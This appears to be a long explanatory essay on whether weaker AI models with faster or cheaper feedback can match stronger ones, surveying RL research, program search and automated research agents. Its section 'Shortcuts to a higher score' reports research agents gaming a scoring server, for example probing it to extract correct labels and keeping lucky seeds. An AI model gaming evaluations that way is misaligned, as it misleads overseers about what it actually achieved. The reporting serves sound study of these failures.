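Training stalls on a hard problem mainly because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced a correct answer within 32 attempts on fewer than half the problems in a common training set. When they trained the model on hard problems alone, it eventually earned some reward on only about 6% of them.

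*QuestA* (2025) proves that if every correct solution has a probability below δ, a training run with about 1/δ total attempts has a constant chance of stalling without ever updating the model. In 50 attempts at the date bug, for example, the weak agent has a 36% chance of never succeeding, which would leave it nothing to learn from.

Noukhovitch's remedy, Never Give Up, spends additional fresh attempts on the hardest problems. The agent gets no hints or other new information, only more chances to succeed by luck, and the ordinary update can then reinforce a success. A high attempt rate therefore helps directly. Sixty copies of the weak agent, together making 600 attempts an hour, would have a 95% chance of a first success on the date bug within 15 minutes. If the pass rate were one in 100,000, reaching the same chance would take about three weeks.

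RL usually needs more than one success to teach a model something new. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies small language models that play a puzzle game in which the player must sometimes give up an initial expectation that the evidence contradicts. Whether RL taught a model to make such a switch depended on the expected number of successful groups over the whole run, and about 35 gave even odds of learning it. With four to eight times the budget, the models learned one switch they had previously failed to learn, as the count had predicted.

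If the same threshold of 35 successful groups held for the date bug, and a successful group meant any group of 16 with at least one correct patch, the weak agent would need about 127 groups, or 2,000 attempts. That would take under three and a half hours at 600 attempts an hour. At a pass rate of one in 10,000, it would need 350,000 attempts, which would take 24 days. There is no reason to expect the threshold to be exactly 35 for a coding agent, but the calculation shows how steeply the number of attempts needed rises as the pass rate falls.

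Progress can also come suddenly, after a long period without any. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models learned previously unsolved coding problems in abrupt transitions, sometimes after hundreds or thousands of training steps. A trainer who stopped early would have concluded that the models could not learn these problems. But *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* found that a substantial fraction of hard problems stay unlearned even though the model occasionally solves them during training. The paper attributes this to flaws in how the model represents those problems, and training on more varied versions of them did not help. The agent already receives rewards on these problems but can't learn from them, so faster feedback would not help.

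### Better use of failures

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tried to learn from groups in which every attempt fails. They noticed that when the model was about to solve a problem for the first time, it tended to be more uncertain near the beginning of its failed attempts, where it was still choosing between several approaches. It settled on one approach sooner on problems that stayed unsolved.

The method compares the model's average uncertainty over the first fifth of an attempt with its average over the whole attempt. When all eight attempts in a group fail, it gives each a penalty between 0 and 1, with the largest going to the attempt where the model was most uncertain at the start. The reasoning is that a penalty redirects the model most easily where it still had plausible alternatives, and would change little where it was already certain of its approach. The method needs no extra attempts or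 outside knowledge and adds about 0.03% to the time per training step.

With 256 attempts, the resulting model solved 80.0% of AIME 2024 and 53.3% of AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% and 46.7% after ordinary GRPO, gains of three and two problems. Giving every failure the same small penalty scored 17.5 points lower on AIME 2024, so the grading seems to matter. On Math-Beyond, the new method reached 35.9%, above ordinary GRPO but below the base model's 39.8%. Results with a Llama model were mixed. The method seems to help a model find its first successes sooner, but there is little sign so far that it lets the model solve problems the base model couldn't solve with enough attempts.

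An agent can also learn by examining its failed attempts. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) argues that restarting from scratch wastes what the failed attempt revealed. In its method, the model sees its failed attempt, works out what went wrong and chooses a different strategy. It also learns when a retry is worthwhile. The model still persists without outside help, but each try depends on the last, so running parallel copies can't speed up the process as easily.

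### Easier tasks and partial solutions

Mixing easier problems into training can limit how much a model improves on hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems and 256 that it solved about 30% or 60% of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first than with the hard problems alone, but it soon levelled off below what training on those alone achieved. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn rewards and so holds back progress on the others. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, progress on the hard problem stopped when the easy one was unrelated. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but training on the hard problem alone was still faster.

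*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the opposite result on a graph-search task. Its base model never found a correct answer, and rewards for partial progress, incentives for variety and finer assignment of credit all failed to get training started. Adding easier examples of the task worked, and the model eventually solved the original version. This was probably because the easier examples required the same procedure on a smaller scale, whereas an easy mathematics problem may be unrelated to a hard one. Somebody has to know the task well enough to construct these examples, so the method brings in outside knowledge, though not the solution itself.

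Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE, adds the opening lines of a correct solution, for example one written by a person, to the problem and instructs the model to build on them. The model then makes its own attempts, and the verifier scores them as usual. Training mixes these guided versions with the original problems. For the date bug, the guidance might be the first few lines of a maintainer's explanation of why leap days break the function. If that raised the weak agent's pass rate from 2% to 20%, the share of groups of 16 with mixed scores would rise from 28% to 97%.

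Qu and colleagues found that the ability carries over to problems without guidance, as it must for the method to be useful. They suggest this happens because the model often backtracks and reconsiders the guidance while reasoning, so it learns what to do in situations it can later reach by itself. On the hard training problems, the model solved 10% more within 16 attempts than with standard RL. On two mathematics competitions from 2025, the best results were 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, up from 48% and 77% for the base model. Adding random variation to the model's choices, or rewarding it for success in any of several attempts, had not made the hard problems more solvable.

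QuestA also uses partial solutions as hints. According to its theory, the number of attempts needed depends on the pass rate with the hint, not without it, so a hint that makes success ten times as likely helps as much as a tenfold increase in speed. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the model write its own hints for problems it never solves, but the model sees the correct answer first.

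| Remedy | What the agent gets | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Never Give Up (Noukhovitch) | More fresh attempts at the hardest problems | None |
| Retrying with the failure in view (*Learning to Persist in Visual Search*) | Its own failed attempt | None |
| Graded penalties (Zhu, Liu and colleagues) | A ranking of its own failures | None |
| Easier examples (*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*) | Rewards within its reach | A suitable series of tasks |
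| Hints based on the answer (*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*) | A clue in its own words | The correct answer |
| Partial solutions (Qu and colleagues; *QuestA*) | The beginning of a correct solution | A worked solution |

An agent working on a problem that nobody has solved can use only the remedies in the first three rows, and perhaps the fourth.

### The ceiling of a training run

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, asked how a model's score grows with the amount of computing spent on RL. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, including one run of 100,000. Scores rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and an S-shaped curve fitted them well:

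R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the average pass rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the earlier part of a long run predicted the later part well.

Suppose the weak agent's average pass rate on a set of bugs is 2%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours, and B is 1.

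| Computing used | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 16% | 31% |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 27% | 55% |
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 29.7% | 59.4% |

The agent reaches the strong agent's 40% after about 1,900 GPU-hours if its ceiling is 60%, but never reaches it if its ceiling is 30%. Faster tests would let the run finish its 100,000 GPU-hours in fewer days, because the hardware would be idle for less time, but the agent's final score would be the same.

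Khatri and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a much larger one, which has 16 expert sub-networks and uses 17 billion parameters at a time. The larger model had a much higher performance ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A sixfold speed advantage would therefore have let the smaller model keep up for a while, but not match the larger model in the end.

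The ceiling also depends on the training procedure. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while several other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. Larger batches and longer attempts slowed early training but raised the ceiling. Shortening attempts to collect more scores per hour may therefore speed up early progress but lower the final result.

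A model that stops improving may not have reached its limit. BroRL restarted progress in one such model by using larger groups. A is a ceiling on the average pass rate, so it can rise when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve, even if it can't solve any new ones.

What the model knows before RL begins probably matters most. Runwal and colleagues compared RL on base models with RL on models that had first had "mid-training", an extra stage of training on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, including worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. Granite-3.3's average over six benchmarks rose from 11.2 to 29.5 with mid-training, and to 41.8 after RL. With RL alone, the model finished about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 points lower in code, and its AIME scores stayed near zero.

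RL had changed the weights by almost the same small amount in both cases, and mid-training had changed them over 400 times more. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that they could closely predict the behaviour of RL-trained models by treating RL as a small, straight-line adjustment to the base model. The same method failed completely for models trained on worked examples. Small weight changes can still improve performance substantially, as Granite's 12-point gain from RL shows. But about the same amount of change achieved far less when the model had not first learned the material, which faster feedback would not have supplied.

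## Weaker models with more feedback compared with stronger models

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) compared training a small model on a task with prompting a larger one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks and compared it mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks came from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past machine-learning competitions. In each task, the agent writes a program that trains a predictive model, and a grader scores the model's predictions on data that the program has not seen.

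Claude worked on each task for 24 hours inside AIDE, a program that stores earlier solutions in a tree and prompts the model to improve them. Yang and colleagues trained the small model until its reward levelled off, which took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs. They then sampled 128 programs from it and took the best score. The table shows averages over three runs for eight of the tasks.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small model, prompted | Small model, trained |
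|---|---|---|---|
| Free-pizza requests (higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.663 |
| Sentiment phrases in tweets (higher) | 0.448 | 0.027 | 0.596 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 (higher) | 0.645 | 0.827 | 0.951 |
| Leaf species (lower) | 0.436 | 0.884 | 0.124 |
| Authors of horror stories (lower) | 0.701 | 0.596 | 0.404 |
| Essay grading (higher) | 0.794 | 0.331 | 0.746 |
| Similarity of patent phrases (higher) | 0.805 | 0.065 | 0.527 |
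| Plant disease (higher) | 0.990 | 0.628 | 0.970 |

The trained model beat Claude on eight of the 12 tasks and was 22% better on average across the whole set. Claude won three tasks and produced no valid submission for the other, detecting insults. On many tasks Claude was far ahead at first, and the small model overtook it only after long training. Prompting the larger models for longer did not reliably help. With 100 hours instead of 24, GPT-4o improved on three tasks but did worse on seven.

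The result has two limits. Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which the small model could already produce a submission in the right format, which excluded tasks where its pass rate might have been zero. The models they compared it with also date from 2024, and current models are far stronger.

Some of Claude's averages were low because its runs varied widely. On the December 2021 task, its score of 0.645 has a standard error of 0.315. The small model won eight tasks after training, but it had already beaten Claude on three of them before training, so those three wins were not due to learning.

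The scoring method probably also favoured the small model. The model's training reward was the grader's score, and the same grader picked the best of its 128 programs. When the grader had only eight programs to choose from, the model scored 0.621 on the pizza task, just below Claude's score.

### Why training favours quick programs

On the pizza task, ordinary training led the small model to a program that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. Slower programs scored 0.65, but training had moved the model away from them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the training system collects scores from programs with different running times.

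Suppose the model chooses between a quick program that takes one minute and a slow one that takes ten, each half the time, and the system gives each kind an hour of machine time. It then completes 60 quick runs and six slow ones. In general, if the model chooses action x with probability π(x) and each run takes time t(x), the number of completed runs in total machine time T is

n(x) = π(x) · T / t(x).

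Each completed run changes the weights in proportion to its advantage, A(x), so the total push towards an action is proportional to π(x)A(x)/t(x). If the quick program has an advantage of 1 and the slow one an advantage of 3, the total pushes are 60 and 18, so training favours the quick program even though the slow one is better.

The correction multiplies each run's update by its duration. The fast program's total push becomes 60 × 1 × 1 = 60 and the slow program's becomes 6 × 10 × 3 = 180, so the slow program gets three times the push, in proportion to its advantage. To avoid very large updates, Yang and colleagues divide each duration by the batch average.

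The factor of 1/t(x) depends on how the system shares out machine time. A machine that always finished one program before starting the next would, in the long run, return each kind of program as often as the model chose it. The bias appears when the system updates the model without waiting for every program to finish. Yang and colleagues' algorithm does this by starting more programs than it needs and updating the model once a set number have finished. If running times are random with an average of t, the chance that a program finishes within a short window is roughly proportional to 1/t. The correction cannot help a program that never finishes in time, because there is no score to multiply. It also makes training noisier, since a few slow runs receive much of the weight in the update.

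With the correction, the model found slower but better programs, and its best scores rose by 3.85% on average. Running times still fell during training, partly because good programs tended to be fast.

### Credit for partial progress

The small model often wrote programs that crashed, and a crash while saving the results earned the same reward as a crash on the first line. Yang and colleagues therefore had a second, frozen copy of the model insert print statements into each program to mark seven stages, such as loading the data, training the model and predicting the test labels.

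A complete failure scores −10, and each stage the program reaches adds 0.1. A program that imports its packages, loads the data and then crashes gets −9.8, while one that fails only at the end gets −9.3. A valid submission gets its real score, generally between −1 and 1. Partial credit can therefore rank failures, but even the maximum is worth much less than a working program. The second copy stays frozen because a model that wrote its own progress messages could learn to print them without doing the work.

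Partial credit raised the best scores by 22% on average compared with ordinary training, a much larger gain than correcting for duration produced. Some runs without partial credit never produced a valid submission, so the model had no success to learn from. Because partial credit can give two failed programs different scores, the model can start learning before its first success.

Half of the training prompts asked the model to improve an earlier solution, which helped on 10 of the 12 tasks. When the model always started from scratch, it scored 0.469 on the leaf species task, which would have been worse than Claude's score.

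### Training on a single open problem

Later researchers applied the same idea to problems where the aim is to beat the best known solution. Most earlier systems for these problems used a fixed model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, stores high-scoring programs and prompts a model to improve them.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that trains the model during the search. In each of 50 steps, the open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts at one problem, and the method updates the model's weights based on the scores. Many attempts start from an earlier solution. The method gives priority to starting points that have led to high scores, but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A run costs about $500.

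The search needs only one excellent solution, so a high average is of little use. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by

e^(βR) / average of e^(βR),

where R is the score and β sets how strongly training favours the best attempts. With β = 20, an attempt that scores 0.9 gets 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 0.8.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately in a competition to write fast GPU code. The table shows the running time of the best program in microseconds. Every cell used the same number of attempts. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

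| Training | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| For the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| For the best score | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier solutions helped much more, even with fixed weights, but beating the best human required training, building on earlier solutions and the special objective together. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the columns is very large.

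The most useful comparison for a weaker model is on three open mathematical problems, in which each program constructs a function that proves a bound. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on these problems with the same 25,600 attempts.

| Model and method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower) | Second autocorrelation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
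| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| gpt-oss-120b, independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenEvolve search | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| AlphaEvolve's best | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |

The small trained model beat the larger fixed model on two of the three problems when the larger model made independent attempts, and on all three when it used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The OpenEvolve comparison is less fair, because its prompts grew so long that many attempts hit the length limit. When the larger model was also trained, it beat the small one on every problem. Training can therefore make up for a large difference in size, provided the larger model isn't trained too.

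TTT-Discover also outscored some systems built on frontier models. In one past programming contest it scored 567,062, compared with 558,026 for ShinkaEvolve, which used several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In another it beat an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by only about 0.005%. It did not beat AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation problem or the best humans in another GPU competition.

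The method needs a score that can improve gradually, such as a running time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave pass-or-fail rewards to future work, so the method would not yet help an agent whose patches for the date bug either pass or fail.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) had earlier trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a similar way. The model slightly improved on the result for packing 26 circles into a square from AlphaEvolve, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro. The same model also beat AlphaEvolve with its weights fixed, so training was not essential to this result. On the first autocorrelation problem, where lower scores are better, the small model set a new record only when it started from AlphaEvolve's own solution. From an ordinary starting program, it reached 1.5068, slightly worse than AlphaEvolve's 1.5032.

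Training still helped more than extra attempts. On all four problems where Wang, Su and colleagues compared the two, the 8-billion-parameter model found a better solution after 65 training steps than after 100 steps of searching with fixed weights, with 512 programs in each step. A model they trained on circle packing also improved faster on other problems, so some of what it learned applied beyond circle packing. But when training always started from the original program, the result was worse than searching without training.

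The tests also included a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which shows how far training and extra attempts can take a very weak model. On circle packing, its best result with fixed weights was 2.249 after 307,200 programs. Training raised this to 2.523. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 2.636 with fixed weights and about a ninth as many programs. Even with training, the smaller model also fell short of the larger one on the other two problems that both attempted.

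### Fast and strong models in program search

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a fast language model over a slower, better one for FunSearch, an early example of this kind of search (*Nature*, 2024). The model wrote short programs, a scorer ran them, and the best ones went into later prompts. The team sampled about a million programs. Because the scorer discarded the bad ones, a low success rate mattered less than it would in ordinary use.

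AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the slower, stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones. It needed thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch had needed millions, and it benefited from stronger models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as a generator that mutates the better programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that selects which to keep.

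Other teams have since found uses for cheaper models in the same loop. *MadEvolve* (2026) searches for cosmology algorithms with several models and gives more work to those whose changes have recently improved a program. Its lightweight models had lower success rates per change, but their contributions were still competitive. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and that open models gave a good balance of quality and cost. Such comparisons with published results do not hold the budget equal, so they can't show how much speed a weaker model needs to make up for its lower capability.

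### Ten iterations against three

*From Search to Research* (Deng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget directly. It gave nine models 50 quantitative finance tasks. In each task, the agent receives an economic hypothesis about Chinese shares and writes a factor, a formula that ranks the shares. In every iteration, it can test and revise the factor using data up to June 2024. A separate evaluator scores the result on the next two years of data, which the agent never sees. The score combines the return relative to risk, how consistently higher-ranked shares do better, and how closely the factor follows the hypothesis, as judged by another language model.

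DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model, scored 83.44 after ten iterations, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75.45 after three. The table shows average scores over five runs and the cost per task in yuan.

| Iterations | DeepSeek score | DeepSeek cost | Opus score | Opus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.35 | 1.43 | 75.45 | 53.03 |
| 6 | 73.51 | 2.51 | 87.69 | 68.71 |
| 10 | 83.44 | 3.25 | 92.50 | 116.94 |

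Opus scored higher than DeepSeek at every equal number of iterations. After six iterations, DeepSeek was still slightly behind Opus's score after three, so it needed between two and about three times as many to catch up. Even after ten, it had not matched Opus's score after six. DeepSeek was much cheaper, however, with its ten iterations costing a sixteenth as much as Opus's three. It could also match Opus's three-iteration score in the same amount of time if it can finish ten iterations while Opus finishes three.

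DeepSeek's score rose to 89.80 when the same ten iterations were divided into five separate searches of two iterations each and the best factor was picked using the development data. That is higher than Opus's score after six iterations. Deng and colleagues tried this with three models but not with Opus, which might also have gained from it.

Extra iterations did not help every weak model this much. DeepSeek-V3.1, the weakest of the nine models, rose from 13.89 to 33.54 by the sixth iteration and then stopped improving. After ten iterations, it still scored lower than every other model had after three. GLM-5.3, by contrast, started about eight points behind Opus and finished level with it after ten iterations, at a third of the cost.

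Deng and colleagues also had two models share a task. When GLM-5.3 did the first three iterations and the weaker Qwen3.7-Plus did the other seven, the score was 76.41. In the opposite order, it was 72.28. Qwen alone had scored 51.06 and GLM alone 92.65. Having the stronger model do the first three iterations therefore raised the weaker model's score by 25 points, but left it 16 points below the stronger model's.

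The search records suggest why. Weaker models often kept adjusting minor settings within one idea and concluded that it had reached its limit. Stronger models were more likely to work out which part was failing and change it. Faster feedback gives a weaker model more results, but the model still has to interpret them.

### What counts as an equal budget

Which agent wins can depend on which resource the researchers hold equal. Suppose the weak and strong agents on the date bug both use 50,000 tokens and six minutes per attempt, but an attempt costs $0.10 for the weak agent and $5 for the strong one. The table shows how much of each resource each agent needs on average to get a correct patch when it makes one attempt at a time.

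| Unit | Weak agent (2%) | Strong agent (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 2.5 |
| Tokens | 2.5 million | 125,000 |
| Time | 5 hours | 15 minutes |
| Money | $5 | $12.50 |

Running one copy at a time, the weak agent beats the strong agent only on cost. Running sixty copies at once cuts its average time to about eight and a half minutes, so it beats one copy of the strong agent on time as well. Its average cost rises to about $8.50, because all sixty copies run for the full six minutes even if one would have been enough. Sixty copies of the strong agent would almost certainly finish in six minutes, but would cost $300.

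Program search adds a complication because attempts by the same model can differ greatly in size. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this with GPT-5-mini on five tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They compared three evolutionary methods, which repeatedly edit earlier programs, with independent sampling, which starts each program from the task description alone. They ran each combination of task and method 40 times, for 200 iterations each time.

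Each new program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens in the evolutionary searches, but 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. An evolutionary prompt has to include the program being edited and some earlier ones, and these grow as the search continues. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution roughly six times as many tokens. At equal tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. The other three, with leads of 23–28%, were all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves spreading points inside a triangle.

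Counting model calls instead of programs barely changed the result, because later calls are also longer. Checking the programs mattered more on one task, scheduling transactions. It reduced an apparent fivefold lead to 2%, because the program behind that lead had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions.

These results may understate the value of evolution, because the evolutionary searches were still improving at the end of the comparison, when independent sampling had almost stopped. The value of evolution also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat independent sampling by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks when both used the same number of tokens, and by more than 50% on one task where GPT-5-mini had gained almost nothing from it.

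*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) also counts every token, including those spent on notes and novelty checks. It used a programming contest in which the model plans a route for a camera car, with a budget of 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below two simpler searches that refined their programs. With more detailed feedback, which gave the result of each test case and any error messages, the model fully repaired 52% of partly failing programs in the next turn, compared with 36% without it. However, the final scores did not clearly differ.

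*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent run its own experiments on a program before submitting it to the official scorer. The agent reached the final quality of rival methods with far fewer official evaluations, but at about the same cost. Needing fewer official evaluations would be a large advantage if each one took a day, but it wouldn't help if they were instant and free.

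Two systems can take different amounts of time to generate about the same number of programs of similar quality. Wang, Su and colleagues generated programs in large batches, which uses a GPU more efficiently than sending requests one by one. Their system produced 204,800 programs in 5.4 hours, while OpenEvolve took 63.6 hours with the same model and hardware. In a longer run without training, the two systems found solutions of similar quality.

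Results depend on how a search is divided as well as on its total size. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved et al., 2026) used the same five tasks and three methods to compare many short independent searches, called seeds, with a few long ones. On a task about sending data between cloud regions at low cost, EvoX came last of the three methods with one seed and first with forty. Most researchers run only one seed, or at most three, so they would have chosen the wrong method as the best.

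The best way to divide a budget also varied. On a task about scheduling work for language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four seeds of 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. The totals are almost equal, but only seeds can run in parallel, so OpenEvolve's search would finish about nine times sooner if every iteration took the same time. A weak model with many parallel copies therefore has the most to gain on tasks where many short searches work best.

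More attempts do not always help. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write prompts for other models. It had models of various sizes propose between one and 15 prompts, then kept the one that scored best on validation data. On a sentiment-classification test, accuracy rose from about 45% with the smallest prompt writers to about 55% with the largest. The number of prompts made little difference at any size, so a small model that wrote 15 prompts did not match a large model that wrote one.

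Fifteen is a small number, and the weak agent on the date bug needs about 25 attempts to match one attempt by the strong agent. The prompt writers also received no feedback between proposals. When Acharya and colleagues added a critique of earlier mistakes, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, though the confidence intervals overlapped. A search that also kept its best prompts and improved them over several rounds beat plain sampling's best result by 3.7 points.

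## Many cheap experiments and good judgement in automated research

On the finance tasks, weaker models often kept adjusting minor settings, while stronger ones looked for the part that was failing. Researchers call this sort of judgement "research taste". *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines it as judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their outcomes. The definition in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes choosing the problem and interpreting the results.

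Part of a researcher's taste is how often their experiments lead to an improvement, which is like an agent's pass rate. Suppose this rate is 2% for one researcher and 40% for another, the same as for the two agents on the date bug. The table shows the average time each researcher needs for one improvement.

| Time per experiment | Researcher with 2% | Researcher with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 hours | 12.5 minutes |
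| 2 hours | 4.2 days | 5 hours |
| 15 hours | 31 days | 1.6 days |

When experiments are short and cheap, the ratio is still 20, but the delay is easier to accept. An agent can get through four hours of mostly failed experiments overnight, but few laboratories would wait or pay for a month of them. A single score further reduces the need for good judgement, because a program can use it to decide which changes to keep, whereas without one somebody has to judge whether each result is an improvement.

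### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026, Karpathy had a coding agent improve the training of a small language model, using a system he called autoresearch. The system is a program search that scores each candidate with a short training run. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes how it works. The agent edits a 630-line training script, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and measures the result with a single number on held-out data. If the number improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else.

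*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Its success rate was just under 3%, close to the weak agent's on the date bug, but it still found an improvement every 2.4 hours on average. If each experiment had taken 15 hours, running 700 in sequence would have taken more than 14 months.

A rule that keeps any better result will sometimes keep a lucky one, and over 700 experiments this can happen many times. Karpathy checked for this by applying all 20 changes to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. This suggests that the improvements were not mostly luck, though it doesn't show how many of the 20 contributed. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on one of his company's models after 37 experiments overnight.

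Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning of models that companies such as Google and Microsoft had used for years. AutoML also runs a loop of experiments, but it tends to choose changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet. His results alone can't show whether the language model's judgement in choosing changes makes the loop much more powerful, because he reported no AutoML run on the same script.

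### Nine agents on one research problem

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested automated research on the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The student had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, and it could learn only from the teacher's labels, which were often wrong.

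They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student with 64.6% accuracy would have a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% would have 0.97. In the study's two main results, two of the researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods, and nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days.

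Each agent had its own workspace and decided for itself what to try. The agents shared findings on a forum, exchanged code and sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. One training run took less than two hours. Together the agents worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Many of their methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the data where the teacher was most confident, then on all the data at a lower learning rate. It scored 0.68, almost three times the human result.

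The agents worked more hours than the two people, who would have worked only 168 hours between them in a week even at twelve hours a day. The people were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could in effect tune against the test set. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, but the gap between the agents and the people is too large for this overestimate to explain most of it.

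Agents made much more progress when each started in a different direction, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In the main experiment, people gave each agent a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Nine agents without these suggestions soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human result.

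Wen and colleagues then applied two of the best methods to mathematics and code, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

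The trial at production scale found no clear benefit. Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about helpful replies, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. Whatever the reason, a method that looked excellent on two small models did not help on a large one, and an agent that only has scores from small models can't discover this.

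### Shortcuts to a higher score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and had the student choose it instead of following the teacher. On the code data, agents ran the programs against tests to see which worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models' solutions were more often correct.

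Other exploits used the scoring server. Agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best by luck and built the next one from it. They also extracted correct labels by changing one prediction at a time. If the score rose, the new label was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these exploits, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions stopped the exploits only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. The researchers had run the main search on the chat data because it was hardest to exploit. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used exploits.

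### Volume or variety

Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste, since agents that run many cheap experiments could find by brute force what a researcher with good taste would have chosen. Wen and colleagues similarly ask whether research needs taste or just diversity.

Their results are stronger evidence for trying varied ideas than for running many experiments. Both teams had nine agents, and the team with varied starting directions did much better. People had chosen those directions, so the result partly reflects human judgement. In development runs, the researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse, because the ideas clustered around self-training and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Claude was evidently unreliable at judging ideas before testing them, but good at changing course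 once results came in.

Every agent in the study ran on Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, so the results don't show whether running more experiments could make up for a weaker model's judgement. One could test this directly by giving a weaker model several times as many agent-hours on the same problem. If the model kept returning to self-training, the extra hours would add little.

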